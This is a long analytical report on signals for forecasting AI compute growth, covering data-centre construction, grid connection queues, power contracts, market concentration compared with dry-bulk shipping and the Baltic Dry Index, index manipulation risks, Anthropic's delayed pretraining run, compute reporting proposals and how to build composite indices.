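Developers planned to complete 140 data centres with a combined demand of 16 GW in 2026. In February, the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the projects to be late and thought some might never open (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Up to 11 GW still showed no sign of construction (Axios, 2026, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*), although building typically takes 12 to 18 months. The satellite analytics firm SynMax also expected delays at about 40% of US sites due in 2026. OpenAI told reporters that its projects were on schedule (Tom's Hardware, *Analytics group signals possible delays*).

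SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* offers a rare comparison of planned and actual data-centre openings. In September 2025, an industry database listed 168 projects, totalling 11 GW, due to open by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 GW of this opened on time, but another 5.3 GW came from projects added to the database later, bringing the total to 10.8 GW, close to the original 11 GW.

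SynMax sells forecasts and chose the test itself, but the result is a useful warning that delays at half the known sites need not mean total capacity is behind schedule. A list made nine months earlier also leaves out projects that will open. The delays and omissions happened to cancel out here, but they may not next time.

MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that 526 of the 583 projects announced in 2025 had not reached the construction stage. Like the other figures here, this is not a cancellation rate, and many of these projects may be waiting for permits, money or power.

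### US construction spending

The US Census Bureau publishes monthly spending on data-centre construction about a month after the month ends. Spending reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, up 8% from September and 93.9% from a year earlier, according to *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026). It was the eleventh monthly rise in a row. The annual rate is roughly twelve times the monthly amount, so spending in October was about $8.8 billion.

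The series covers the buildings but not the servers and chips inside them (Axios, 2026). Epoch AI puts construction costs at about $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so $105.2 billion a year would pay for nearly 9 GW. This conversion is rough because the $12 billion includes land, which the Census Bureau leaves out, and because some of the new buildings will house ordinary cloud servers.

Monthly U.S. figures for private office construction, the category that contains data centres, have bigger problems than random error. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026) gives a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points for the monthly change. But the bureau does not adjust the figures for price changes, revises them later, and warns that a trend in one type of construction can take eight months to establish.

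Spending also reacts slowly because it includes projects that began many months ago. Suppose each project takes 12 months and costs the same every month. If developers started no new projects, spending would fall by only a twelfth in the first month, about as much as it rose in October.

The value of new construction starts reacts sooner. Guckes and Bell (2026), in *July 2026 Data Center Report*, counted $58.1 billion of US starts in the first five months of 2026, more than four times the figure for the same period of 2025. May's starts were worth $7.9 billion, the eighth-highest monthly total on record but below the average of about $12.6 billion for the previous four months. A few huge projects can dominate a month's total, so a forecaster should average several months before concluding that construction is slowing.

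### Requests to connect to the grid

A developer that wants grid power for a large site applies to the local utility, which studies whether its lines and substations can supply it. Requests from large users to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Utility Dive reported that the total had reached about 474 GW by August 2026, with data centres accounting for about 90% of it. Record demand on the Texas grid was 85.5 GW, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026).

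Very little of this capacity exists. LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial tracker of ERCOT's reports, gives these figures for March 2026:

| | Capacity | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | about 410 GW | 100% |
| Approved to energise | 9.0 GW | 2.2% |
| Operating | 3.9 GW | 0.9% |

Most of the requests were less than a year old, so this doesn't mean that developers will cancel 99% of them. The approved capacity is 14% of the 63 GW in the queue at the end of 2024, and the operating capacity is 6%. Those shares are still low, but many of the older projects may also need several more years.

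Government decisions can affect the figures as much as developers' decisions do. On 3 August 2026, the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, ordered a pause in new data-centre connections until the state had audited the projects. The research firm BNEF estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of data-centre load (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 sites for the audit (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

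ERCOT also stopped its old process for tracking requests on 10 July and now studies projects in batches, so later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. Adding up the queues of different grids would mix different kinds of project, because grids define them differently. ERCOT's first batch includes about 300 data centres of 75 MW or more, whereas California's grid operator has proposed a threshold of 50 MW, according to Interconnection.fyi.

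### Duplicate and speculative requests

Suppose ten developers each want to build one 1 GW site. Each requests power in four places, intending to build wherever the connection comes first. The queues then contain 40 GW of requests for 10 GW of planned sites. If the grid operators introduce a large filing fee and each developer withdraws two of its four requests, the total halves to 20 GW, but the developers still build ten sites.

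| | Real plans | Requests per site | Total requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fee | 10 GW | 4 | 40 GW |
| After the fee | 10 GW | 2 | 20 GW |
| No fee, longer waits for power | 10 GW | 6 | 60 GW |
| No fee, longer waits and fewer plans | 7 GW | 6 | 42 GW |

In the last row, developers have given up 30% of their plans, yet total requests are higher than at the start. Longer waits encourage developers to apply in more places, so a shortage of grid capacity can make demand appear to grow.

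Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that many requests for grid connections in Texas appear to come from hyperscalers considering several sites. A Texas law now requires developers to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state and to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study. Disclosure should help more than the fee, which is tiny compared with the roughly $30 billion it costs to build and equip a site with 1 GW of total facility power.

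A speculative request is a different problem, because it may have no real plan behind it. A landowner with no tenant and no money to build might apply in the hope of selling the site with a power connection. Data Center Richness reports that Aurora Energy Research was tracking 277 GW of planned data centres, including 145 GW from companies that had never operated one. Some newcomers will succeed, as Crusoe did at Abilene, but a forecaster should give their plans less weight.

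Grid operators often can't tell which requests are speculative. An ERCOT official told the board that some requests might be speculative while others were stuck in utilities' backlogs, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. ERCOT knew little more than the size, timing and rough location of many requests. Requests with a signed agreement and a deposit are a better signal than the total.

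### Power purchase agreements

A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract, often for ten years or more, to buy electricity from a particular plant or supplier. It commits the buyer far more than a connection request does. In June 2026, PJM, the largest US grid operator, began matching large users with companies willing to build new plants for them (PJM, 2026).

Most contract prices are private. In one of the best-known contracts, Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island, which the owner, Constellation, planned to restart in 2028. Analysts at the bank Jefferies estimated the price at $110 to $115 per megawatt-hour, well above typical wholesale prices.

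Even at that price, electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Each chip at Abilene accounts for about 2.9 kilowatts of total facility power, which would cost about 32 cents an hour at $110 per megawatt-hour. B200 chips rented for an average of $3.82 an hour in private deals in April 2026. Doubling the power price would therefore do little to discourage a developer with customers waiting, so high contract prices are a sign of scarce power rather than an approaching slowdown.

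The lead time depends on whether the plant already exists. An existing plant can supply a data centre as soon as the connection is ready, but the contract adds no electricity to the grid. A new plant takes years and may never open, and there is no public count of cancelled contracts. Some sites also don't appear in these records. According to Epoch AI, at least three of Stargate's seven US sites are due to use their own gas plants, partly to avoid the grid queue.

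### Capacity auctions

PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, an area that includes the large cluster of data centres in northern Virginia. In its capacity auctions, it pays power plants to be available in a future year. The amount of capacity it tries to buy depends on a forecast of peak demand, which includes demand from planned data centres.

The auctions normally take place three years ahead, but delays have shortened the notice. In July 2026, PJM held the auction for the year that begins in June 2028. The price was $325 per megawatt-day, 2.5% lower than in the previous auction, because both auctions hit a regulated price cap and the cap had come down slightly. PJM's shortfall against its reliability requirement grew from about 6,500 MW to 6,831 MW. Without the cap, the price would have been nearly $555, according to Utility Dive. While a cap applies, the shortfall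 and the simulated price without the cap are more informative than the official price.

The forecast behind the auction is also uncertain. PJM planned to buy an extra 6,800 MW to help fill the gap, but postponed the purchase in September after federal regulators approved only part of the plan (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). Local utilities then lowered their forecasts for large users. Jefferies analysts now think the purchase could be as small as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

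That is a cut of 91%, but the 6,170 MW removed from the purchase is only about 4% of the capacity PJM needs. A shortage is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest change in forecast demand can almost eliminate it. The lower forecasts would be a sign of slower AI scaling only if they reflect cancelled projects. Utilities may instead have removed requests that were never likely to become data centres.

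PJM's market monitor attributed nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four capacity auctions to data centres, as Howland reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026).

### Gas turbines and transformers

Turbines for power plants and transformers for substations take years to arrive. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025. Orders for this equipment can therefore come before building work starts, particularly at a site with its own gas plant.

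Manufacturers' totals often combine firm orders with weaker commitments. In autumn 2025, the American manufacturer GE Vernova reported 62 GW of gas turbines on order or reserved, of which 29 GW were reserved places in the production schedule. A customer can give up a reservation more easily than an order. Many customers are also power companies with no connection to AI.

The backlog can also rise while demand weakens. If a manufacturer delivers 20 GW of turbines a year and new orders fall from 40 GW to 30 GW, the backlog still grows by 10 GW. New orders would show the change much sooner.

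Cancellations are just as easy to misread. According to Energy Central, about 35% of the gas projects that applied to a Texas state fund had withdrawn by late 2025, with developers citing turbine shortages among their reasons. Developers withdrew partly because too many other buyers wanted the same turbines, so the cancellations reflected limited supply, not weak demand for power.

### The $3 trillion of commitments

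By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). Most of this is at the contracted stage. The companies have promised to pay for buildings, equipment and energy, but much of the capacity is not yet under construction.

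The total is a poor guide to how much capacity is coming, because it includes leases of up to 30 years, energy and some items unrelated to AI. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* counts more than 50 GW of new US capacity that listed companies have announced for 2030 or earlier, much of it still at the planning stage. At about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, 50 GW would cost $1.5 trillion to build and equip.

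Longer leases can also raise the total without adding capacity. A company that rents a building for $500 million a year commits to $5 billion under a ten-year lease and $10 billion under a 20-year one. Company accounts offer a more useful figure, because US rules require firms to disclose large leases they have signed but not yet begun. A data-centre lease usually begins when the building is ready for the tenant, so if this figure falls without a matching rise in leases already running, companies may be signing fewer new ones.

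## Whether a few actors can move or hide the signal

The BDI records a price rather than throughput, and a single mining company or government can move it a long way. The usual caveat about comparing freight with AI computing, that no single actor controls the flows freight rates reflect, therefore overstates how hard the index is to influence. The caveat is based on a difference in concentration. Five companies account for the $3 trillion of commitments in Bloomberg's count, while the largest shipowner has only around 3% of the dry bulk fleet.

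### Freight moves caused by one company or state

Ship ownership is spread across many firms, but a few firms own most of the iron ore, which is the largest cargo. The table compares the approximate yearly shipments of the four biggest iron ore exporters with the 1.71 billion tonnes of ore shipped by sea in 2025.

| Company | Shipments a year | Share of seaborne iron ore |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Tinto | about 325 million tonnes | 19% |
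| Vale | about 315 million tonnes | 18% |
| BHP | about 290 million tonnes | 17% |
| Fortescue | about 200 million tonnes | 12% |
| Total | about 1,130 million tonnes | 66% |

Three of the four ship mainly from Western Australia, so Capesize rates in the Pacific depend heavily on whether a few charterers need ships in a given week. The Business Times reported that more miners entered the market during the first week of December 2026, and four were active by Thursday. The price of shipping ore to China rose from $14.40–$15.00 a tonne to nearly $16.00.

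Buying is concentrated by country more than by company. China takes about three quarters of the ore, but its largest steelmaker, Baowu, produces only around 13% of the country's steel. In 2022 the Chinese government set up a state company, China Mineral Resources Group, to negotiate ore purchases for many of the mills. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that the group had told mills to stop buying some of BHP's ore during a dispute over prices. An order like that can change freight rates without changing China's total imports. Brazil is about three times as far from China as Western Australia is, so replacing 10 million tonnes of Australian ore with Brazilian ore would raise demand for ships as much as importing an extra 20 million tonnes from Australia.

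The clearest case of one company affecting the index began on 25 January 2019, when a dam holding mine waste collapsed at Vale's mine near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Vale closed similar dams, courts and regulators stopped work at other sites, and the company's output fell from about 385 million tonnes in 2018 to 302 million in 2019. The lost ore equaled 5% to 6% of world seaborne iron ore trade, and a larger share of tonne-miles because ore from Brazil travels farther than average. The BDI fell from about 905 points on the day of the collapse to 595 on 11 February.

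Not all of that 34% fall was due to Vale. The index had already dropped from about 1,280 at the start of January, and Chinese New Year fell on 5 February. But February 2019 was one of the months when Kilian's corrected index falsely signalled a world recession, partly because of the accident. By early September the BDI had passed 2,500 points, partly because Vale had reopened a large mine and partly because owners had taken ships out of service to fit exhaust-cleaning equipment.

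Governments can move the index faster. On Friday 10 October 2025, China announced port fees for ships owned or operated by Americans or by companies in which Americans held at least 25%. The fees took effect the following Tuesday, at 400 yuan per net ton, a measure of a ship's cargo space. A typical Capesize would have owed about $3.3 million per voyage, more than the whole freight bill for a cargo of Australian ore.

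Carvalho (2025) reports in *Baltic Dry Index Dips* that the BDI rose 10.7% on the Monday and fell 5.7% on the Tuesday, to 2,022 points. These percentages imply that it went from about 1,937 to 2,144 and then down to 2,022, a net rise of about 4% in two working days. Capesizes caused all of Tuesday's fall, as rates for the two smaller classes rose slightly. Carvalho linked the fall to lower iron ore prices as worries about supply eased. China also exempted ships built in its own yards that day. Few cargoes can have changed course between Friday and Tuesday, so the index was reflecting charterers' and owners' expectations about which ships would be able to call at Chinese ports.

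### Rules against pressure on brokers

Anyone who wants to push the BDI up or down could also try to influence the brokers on its panels. Shipowners and charterers cannot join these panels, and the Baltic Exchange's *Providing independent assessments* adds that panellists do not invest in the markets they report on. It lists 11 firms for Capesizes, 16 for Panamaxes and 10 for Supramaxes. Many serve on more than one panel, so there are 21 firms in total, five of which cover all three classes.

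The Baltic Exchange's *Circular 24/20 Commitment to Panellists' Confidentiality & Eliminating Market Coercion* requires panellists to report anyone who tries to influence their estimates beyond normal discussion of the market. Whistleblowers can email the Exchange or send it a sealed letter. The Exchange also reviews whether each panel represents a cross-section of the market, including brokers who work for owners, operators and charterers. PricewaterhouseCoopers audits the Exchange each year against UK benchmark law and the principles of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, according to the Baltic Exchange's *Panellists*.

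Bribing or pressuring brokers would also have little effect. If a charterer persuaded three of the 11 Capesize brokers to lower their estimates by $1,000 a day on every route, and all 11 reported on every route, the Capesize average would fall by $273 a day and the BDI by 11 points, or about 0.4% at November's level. The charterer could have a much bigger effect by holding back real cargoes for a week, and no rule of the Exchange forbids that.

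No actor can set the Baltic Dry Index or keep it at a chosen level for long, because thousands of ships and many other cargoes respond to any change. But one large miner can affect it for months, and a government can affect it overnight.

### Concentration in AI computing

AI computing is more concentrated than dry bulk shipping at nearly every stage. The shares below are rounded estimates for 2025 and early 2026.

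| Stage | Largest supplier | Approximate share | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | just over 60% of AI computing power | Google and Amazon supply most of the rest |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC | nearly all leading AI chips; 70% of all contract chipmaking | Samsung, Intel |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | probably over 80% for leading AI chips | ASE, Amkor |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | more than half | Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the rest |

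An accident that stopped a tenth of TSMC's advanced production would cut the supply of nearly all leading AI chips by about a tenth some months later. That would be a bigger shock to AI computing than the Brumadinho disaster was to iron ore.

Spending on data centres is also concentrated. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives the capital spending that four companies plan for this year. Kutler reports that Goldman Sachs estimates the total for hyperscalers worldwide at $1.019 trillion.

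| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Share of Goldman Sachs total |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | 22% |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | 20% |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | 17% |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | 14% |
| Four companies | up to about $740 billion | 73% |

The shares are rough, because Amazon's spending includes warehouses and Goldman Sachs may define capital spending differently from the companies.

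### The effect of one firm's plan on the total

If Amazon cut its plan by a fifth, the world total would fall by about 4%. If a shipowner with 3% of the fleet scrapped a fifth of its ships, the fleet would shrink by 0.6%.

The same comparison works for ordinary changes of plan. If firms change their plans independently of one another, and each by a similar percentage, then:

**Typical change in total = typical change per firm × √(sum of squared market shares)**

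For the four companies above, plus ten equal firms sharing the remaining 27%, the square root is 0.38. For a hundred equal shipowners, it would be 0.1. If each firm's plans typically change by 20% in a year, total AI spending would change by 7.6% and the shipowners' total by only 2%. Both totals can change by more than this because firms all react to the same news about AI rather than deciding independently. Still, one company's cash flow or strategy can cause a sizeable change in AI spending, so a forecaster should keep a separate record for each large firm.

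A cut by one firm also doesn't necessarily slow the growth of compute. While chips are scarce, another customer will usually take them, as Microsoft took the land at Abilene that OpenAI gave up. Growth slows only if no other customer has the money, electricity and buildings to use the chips.

### Capacity that never reaches the rental market

The biggest users own their chips or rent them under long private contracts. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes the compute market as fragmented, with most prices set in opaque deals between two parties. It cites an estimate by the economist Federico Bandi that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 provided computing worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year.

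Rental prices can therefore fail to reflect a large change or exaggerate a small one. Suppose customers rent 10% of the world's AI chips on short terms, and large firms own the rest or hold them on long contracts. One AI lab then returns 2% of the world's chips to their owner, who offers them for short-term rental. The short-term supply grows by a fifth, although the total number of chips stays the same. If every 1% cut in price raises demand by about 1%, the rental price falls by about 17%.

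Now suppose a hyperscaler cancels an order for the same number of chips that it had meant to use itself. The world will have 2% fewer chips than planned, but the rental price may not move. A forecaster who watched only rental prices would see a slump in the first case but miss the drop in planned supply in the second.

### The timing and wording of disclosures

Much of what outsiders know about these private plans comes from the companies, which choose when to disclose figures and how to describe them. In November 2025, Nvidia told investors that it foresaw $500 billion of revenue from its Blackwell and Rubin chips. The figure covered 2025 and 2026, so it included chips that customers had already received. Anyone who took it for the value of future orders would have overestimated the coming growth.

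Companies can also move spending off their own accounts. In October 2025, Meta moved its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana into a $27 billion joint venture. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80%, and Meta agreed to lease the buildings. The venture then bore most of the construction costs, so Meta's own capital spending would understate how much was being built for it. The change in ownership would not affect what satellite images of the site showed.

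Companies can do all this without being dishonest. Securities law punishes listed companies for false statements to investors, but they can usually hold a press conference to announce a new site and later drop the project quietly. Announcements are therefore likely to show a speed-up earlier and more clearly than a slowdown.

### Gaming a measure that people watch

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. If investors or governments began to rely on an index of AI compute, firms would have reasons to influence it. A developer trying to raise money might file more requests for grid power, while a company facing a legal limit on compute might report fewer chips than it has.

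Futures add a direct financial motive to move the signal. The law firm Willkie (2026) notes that the CFTC is asking whether contracts can be safe from manipulation when their underlying price series come partly from rates that providers post themselves. The CFTC warns that "dominant market participants may wield significant pricing power". Its rules require exchanges to watch for manipulation, and Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026) lists the small number of providers among the reasons this may be hard.

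A provider could manipulate an index of posted prices at little cost. In a hypothetical case, a provider whose prices make up 10% of an index holds 10,000 futures contracts, each for 730 GPU-hours, and will profit if the index rises. It raises its posted price by 30 cents an hour, which lifts the index by 3 cents and earns it $219,000 if the higher price lasts through the settlement period. The increase may lose it customers if it has chips to rent, but costs it nothing if it has sold out. Posted prices are therefore easiest to manipulate during a shortage, when forecasters most need them. Limiting the number of contracts one firm can hold would reduce the profit, and basing the index on completed rentals would make manipulation harder.

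### CME's stake and the lessons of Libor

CME Group plans to settle its futures against Silicon Data's prices and owns part of the company. Its venture arm took part in Silicon Data's $30.5 million funding round in August 2026, along with the trading firms DRW, Jump, Wintermute and Tectonic. The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* points out that several likely users of the futures therefore own shares in the company that publishes the price. Carmen Li, Silicon Data's chief executive, wants it to be "the independent referee" for compute.

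Li also runs Compute Exchange, a chip marketplace that supplies some of the index's data. According to Kutler, Don Wilson of DRW, who co-founded Compute Exchange, defends the index as robust and hard to manipulate because it draws on many neoclouds and does not depend on the prices of a few hyperscalers. That range of sources is an advantage over a narrower index, but Wilson has a financial interest in both companies.

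Shipping has similar ties. The Singapore Exchange, which clears freight derivatives, has owned the Baltic Exchange since 2016. Ownership doesn't let it submit prices, but does give it a reason to favour rules that increase trading. The Baltic Exchange has openly changed the BDI to suit traders.

The London Interbank Offered Rate (Libor) shows what can happen when interested parties submit the estimates behind an index. Libor was an average of the interest rates at which large banks estimated they could borrow from one another, and it determined payments on contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Traders at several banks asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to raise or lower them by a few hundredths of a percentage point, so that the traders would profit on their own bets. The calculation discarded the highest and lowest quarter of the estimates, but that did not stop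 them. Barclays paid about $450 million in 2012 to settle with American and British authorities, and other banks later paid much more.

The other form of misreporting matters more for early warning. During the financial crisis, some banks reported rates that were too low, because high rates would have suggested that lenders distrusted them. Banks were barely lending to each other for longer than a few days, so there were few deals to check the estimates against. Libor therefore understated the strain on banks just when the information was most valuable. AI companies could face the same temptation in a downturn, because a cloud company with empty data halls would not want its lenders to know.

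Regulators replaced the dollar version of Libor with a rate based on a huge volume of overnight loans. Compute doesn't trade in such volume yet, so its indices will have to rely on safeguards like the Baltic Exchange's, including barring buyers and sellers from setting the figures and publishing outside audits. The CFTC extended its review of CME's two contracts to 9 November 2026, citing "novel or complex issues" (EconoTimes, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*, 2026).

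### Anthropic's delayed training run

Some decisions about scaling leave no trace in hardware data. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related projects.

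Anthropic can use the chips meant for the delayed training run to serve customers or run smaller experiments, so chip sales, electricity use and the heat from data centres could all look the same as before. Anthropic returned some rented chips in November, but a forecaster could not have inferred the delay from that, because companies return chips for many reasons.

Even after the announcement, outsiders could not check whether it was true. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim. This is reasonable, but it relies on people inside the company rather than public data.

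Estimates differ on how much a forecaster loses by missing such a delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Amodei is considering a company's lead over its rivals, while Lifland is considering when dangerous capabilities arrive. A six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead even if research that continues in the meantime makes up most of the lost progress.

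Lifland expects more from another measure, which is just as invisible from outside because it would not change any chip orders or power contracts. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. He estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of rapid AI progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

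### Direct reporting and inspection

Concentration also helps regulators, because they need to question only a few firms. Reports from the four companies in the spending table would cover roughly 73% of the total. The same coverage in shipping would take at least 25 owners, because none holds more than about 3% of the fleet. In iron ore, the four big miners already publish their shipments every quarter, and those reports cover about two thirds of the trade.

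Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a reporting system for AI companies:

1. Each company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what type of chip and for how many hours.
2. It sorts the jobs by purpose, such as serving customers or research on capabilities, and converts the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents.
3. It publishes the share of compute that went to each purpose, and an independent auditor verifies the figures.

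In their example report, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers, while 7% is idle. Such a report could have shown whether Anthropic's delay reduced the compute it used to build stronger models, which rental prices and satellite images can't show.

The proposal has weaknesses that Larsen and Dean partly acknowledge. They find it hard to define capabilities research precisely, since much safety work also makes models more capable. A company could also leave some of its chips out of the log, and outside estimates would catch only a large omission. Satellite estimates are too uncertain to expose a company that declared 400 MW of IT power at a site and hid another 100 MW. To catch a smaller omission, inspectors would have to count the chips on site or check purchase records.

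Reporting also depends on political support. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the US government about their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A voluntary system could lose members too, and a company would be most tempted to leave when its figures became embarrassing.

Anthropic has given outsiders more access than most developers have. Amodei writes that outside evaluators have begun working inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and he wants the law to require this of every frontier developer. Such evaluators could confirm that a training run had not started, but their agreements would determine whether they could tell the public.

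## Combining the signals and testing for a change

A forecaster who cannot see AI companies' own records has to rely on rental prices, trade figures, company accounts and building records. Watching each of these separately leads to many false alarms. Suppose the forecaster follows ten unrelated series and reacts whenever one falls two standard deviations below its average. (The standard deviation measures how far a series typically is from its average.) Each series will fall that far by chance in about 2.3% of months, so at least one of the ten will do so in 94% of uneventful years.

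A composite index averages the series first, which cancels part of the noise. The 16-series composite that Baumeister and Guérin tested forecast world GDP growth better than industrial production, steel, commodity prices or freight rates did alone.

### Choosing the target

Which signals to combine depends on what the composite should predict. Installed compute is the easiest to predict, because chips, buildings and power connections are its physical parts. The size of the largest training run depends as much on how one company decides to use its chips as on the hardware available, as Anthropic's delay showed. Model capability is even less closely tied to hardware, because better algorithms can raise it without new chips.

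A composite built for one of these targets can fail on another. A month of heavy chip deliveries to cloud companies that serve customers would raise installed compute but might have no effect on the largest training run. The examples below therefore use a single target, installed compute.

### From raw series to scores

The Baltic Exchange can add the averages for its three ship classes because all three are in dollars a day. The signals in a compute composite have no common unit. Adding a rental price in dollars an hour to construction starts in billions of dollars and grid requests in gigawatts gives a meaningless total, since merely restating the grid requests in megawatts would multiply their influence by a thousand.

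Growth rates make signals measured in different units comparable. Tripling in a year is an increase of about 0.092 a month in the natural logarithm, and doubling is about 0.058.

Some series swing much more than others, so the next step is to standardise them:

**Score = (growth this month − average growth) ÷ standard deviation of growth**

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Series | Growth this month | Average | Standard deviation | Score |
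|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory exports, adjusted for price | 5% | 3% | 4% | +0.5 |
| Chip factory revenue | 1% | 3% | 2% | −1.0 |
| Construction starts | −6% | 4% | 20% | −0.5 |
| Simple average | 0% | | | −0.33 |

The small slowdown in factory revenue is more unusual than the 6% fall in construction starts. That fall is the most dramatic growth figure, but it is unremarkable for such a volatile series. The average score of −0.33 needs rescaling before comparison with an alarm threshold, because an average varies less than the individual scores. If the three series are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.58, so this month's average is 0.58 standard deviations below normal.

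Standardising the signals requires past data to calculate their averages, and the data for AI computing cover only a boom. A score of zero would mean growth at the average rate since 2022, so slower but still rapid growth would look like a slump. The baseline would also shift as new data arrived, which was Hamilton's complaint about the trend in Kilian's freight index.

The series also refer to different dates. Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 wants to predict how much compute will enter use in September 2027. The relevant construction starts happened mostly in 2026, so those figures are available, but the relevant TSMC revenue won't come until about March to July 2027. An index that combined the latest value of every series would mix information about supply in 2028 with information about supply next month.

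It is better to build a separate composite for each horizon. One for a year or more ahead could use construction starts, signed power contracts and new turbine orders. Another for three months ahead could add memory exports and TSMC's revenue, which are more reliable signs that capacity will follow.

### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are the simplest choice and are hard to manipulate after the fact, but they overcount signals that nearly duplicate each other. South Korean memory exports, Taiwanese server exports and US server imports can all record the same memory chips, so a composite with all three counts memory prices three times.

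Weights based on market share suit series of the same kind. For example, an index of chip shipments could reasonably give Nvidia just over 60% of the weight, because Nvidia supplies that share of AI computing power. Market shares make no sense as weights for successive stages of production, because every AI chip needs a wafer, memory, packaging and electricity.

For those stages, even an average can mislead. Suppose wafer output grows by 60%, memory by 20%, packaging by 50% and available power by 40%. The average is 42.5%, but once stocks run out, the supply of working chips can grow by only about 20%. The lowest figure is therefore a better guide to supply than the average, although measurement error biases it downward. If all four stages grew at the same rate and each measurement had an error of about 10 percentage points, the lowest would typically be 10 points too low.

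A common-factor model estimates the weights from the data. It finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the series' shared movement as possible, and gives a low weight to any series that moves independently of the others. This reduces noise, but it weights series by how closely they move together, regardless of their importance. In a compute composite, the strongest common factor could easily be the price of memory.

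### The New York Fed's supply chain index

The New York Fed's Global Supply Chain Pressure Index (GSCPI) is a useful model because it combines unlike series and is designed to remove the effects of demand. Gianluca Benigno, Julian di Giovanni, Jan Groen and Adam Noble introduced it on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics (2022). Six of its 27 series are transport costs: the BDI, the Harpex index of container-ship hire, and four US air-freight price indices. The other 21 come from surveys of manufacturers, which cover delivery times, order backlogs and stocks of purchased parts in seven economies: China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the euro area, the UK and the US.

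The economists build the index in five steps:

1. They run a regression that predicts each economy's delivery times, backlogs and stocks from its new orders in the same month and the previous two. New orders stand in for customer demand.
2. They predict the six transport costs in a similar way, using world averages of new orders and of the quantities that manufacturers purchase.
3. They keep the residuals, the part of each series that demand does not explain.
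4. They extract the common factor from the 27 sets of residuals. The same calculation fills gaps in the data, because some series start years later than others.
5. They scale the result so that zero is the historical average and one unit is one standard deviation.

The BDI hardly affects the result. According to FreightWaves' *New index measures supply chain pressure*, its weight is 0.02, the smallest of the 27, while each economy's delivery times have a weight of 0.30 to 0.35. The economists told FreightWaves that they included the BDI "based on data availability".

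They also concede that the index probably still reflects some demand, particularly during the 2008 financial crisis. A regression removes only the part of demand that its proxies capture, and only if the relationship stays the same in a crisis.

The index rose only slightly in the first full month of the Iran war, from 0.54 in February 2026 to 0.68 in March (Air Freight News, 2026). It jumped to 1.82 in April, its highest level in nearly four years, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Data Shows Global Supply Chain Pressure Hits 4-Year High*. The bank published the April figure in early May, more than two months after the war began. A separate index from the supply chain company GEP (2026), which surveys 27,000 businesses a month, also jumped only in April, from 0.57 to 1.64. Ships that had already left the Gulf kept arriving in March, so many factories would not yet have noticed a delay.

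Both composites confirmed a shock that was already in the news, but they were more useful for measuring its size and identifying when it ended. Derby (2026) reported in *NY Fed says supply chain pressures eased in June* that the GSCPI fell from 1.81 in May to 1.25 in June as the effects of the war began to fade.

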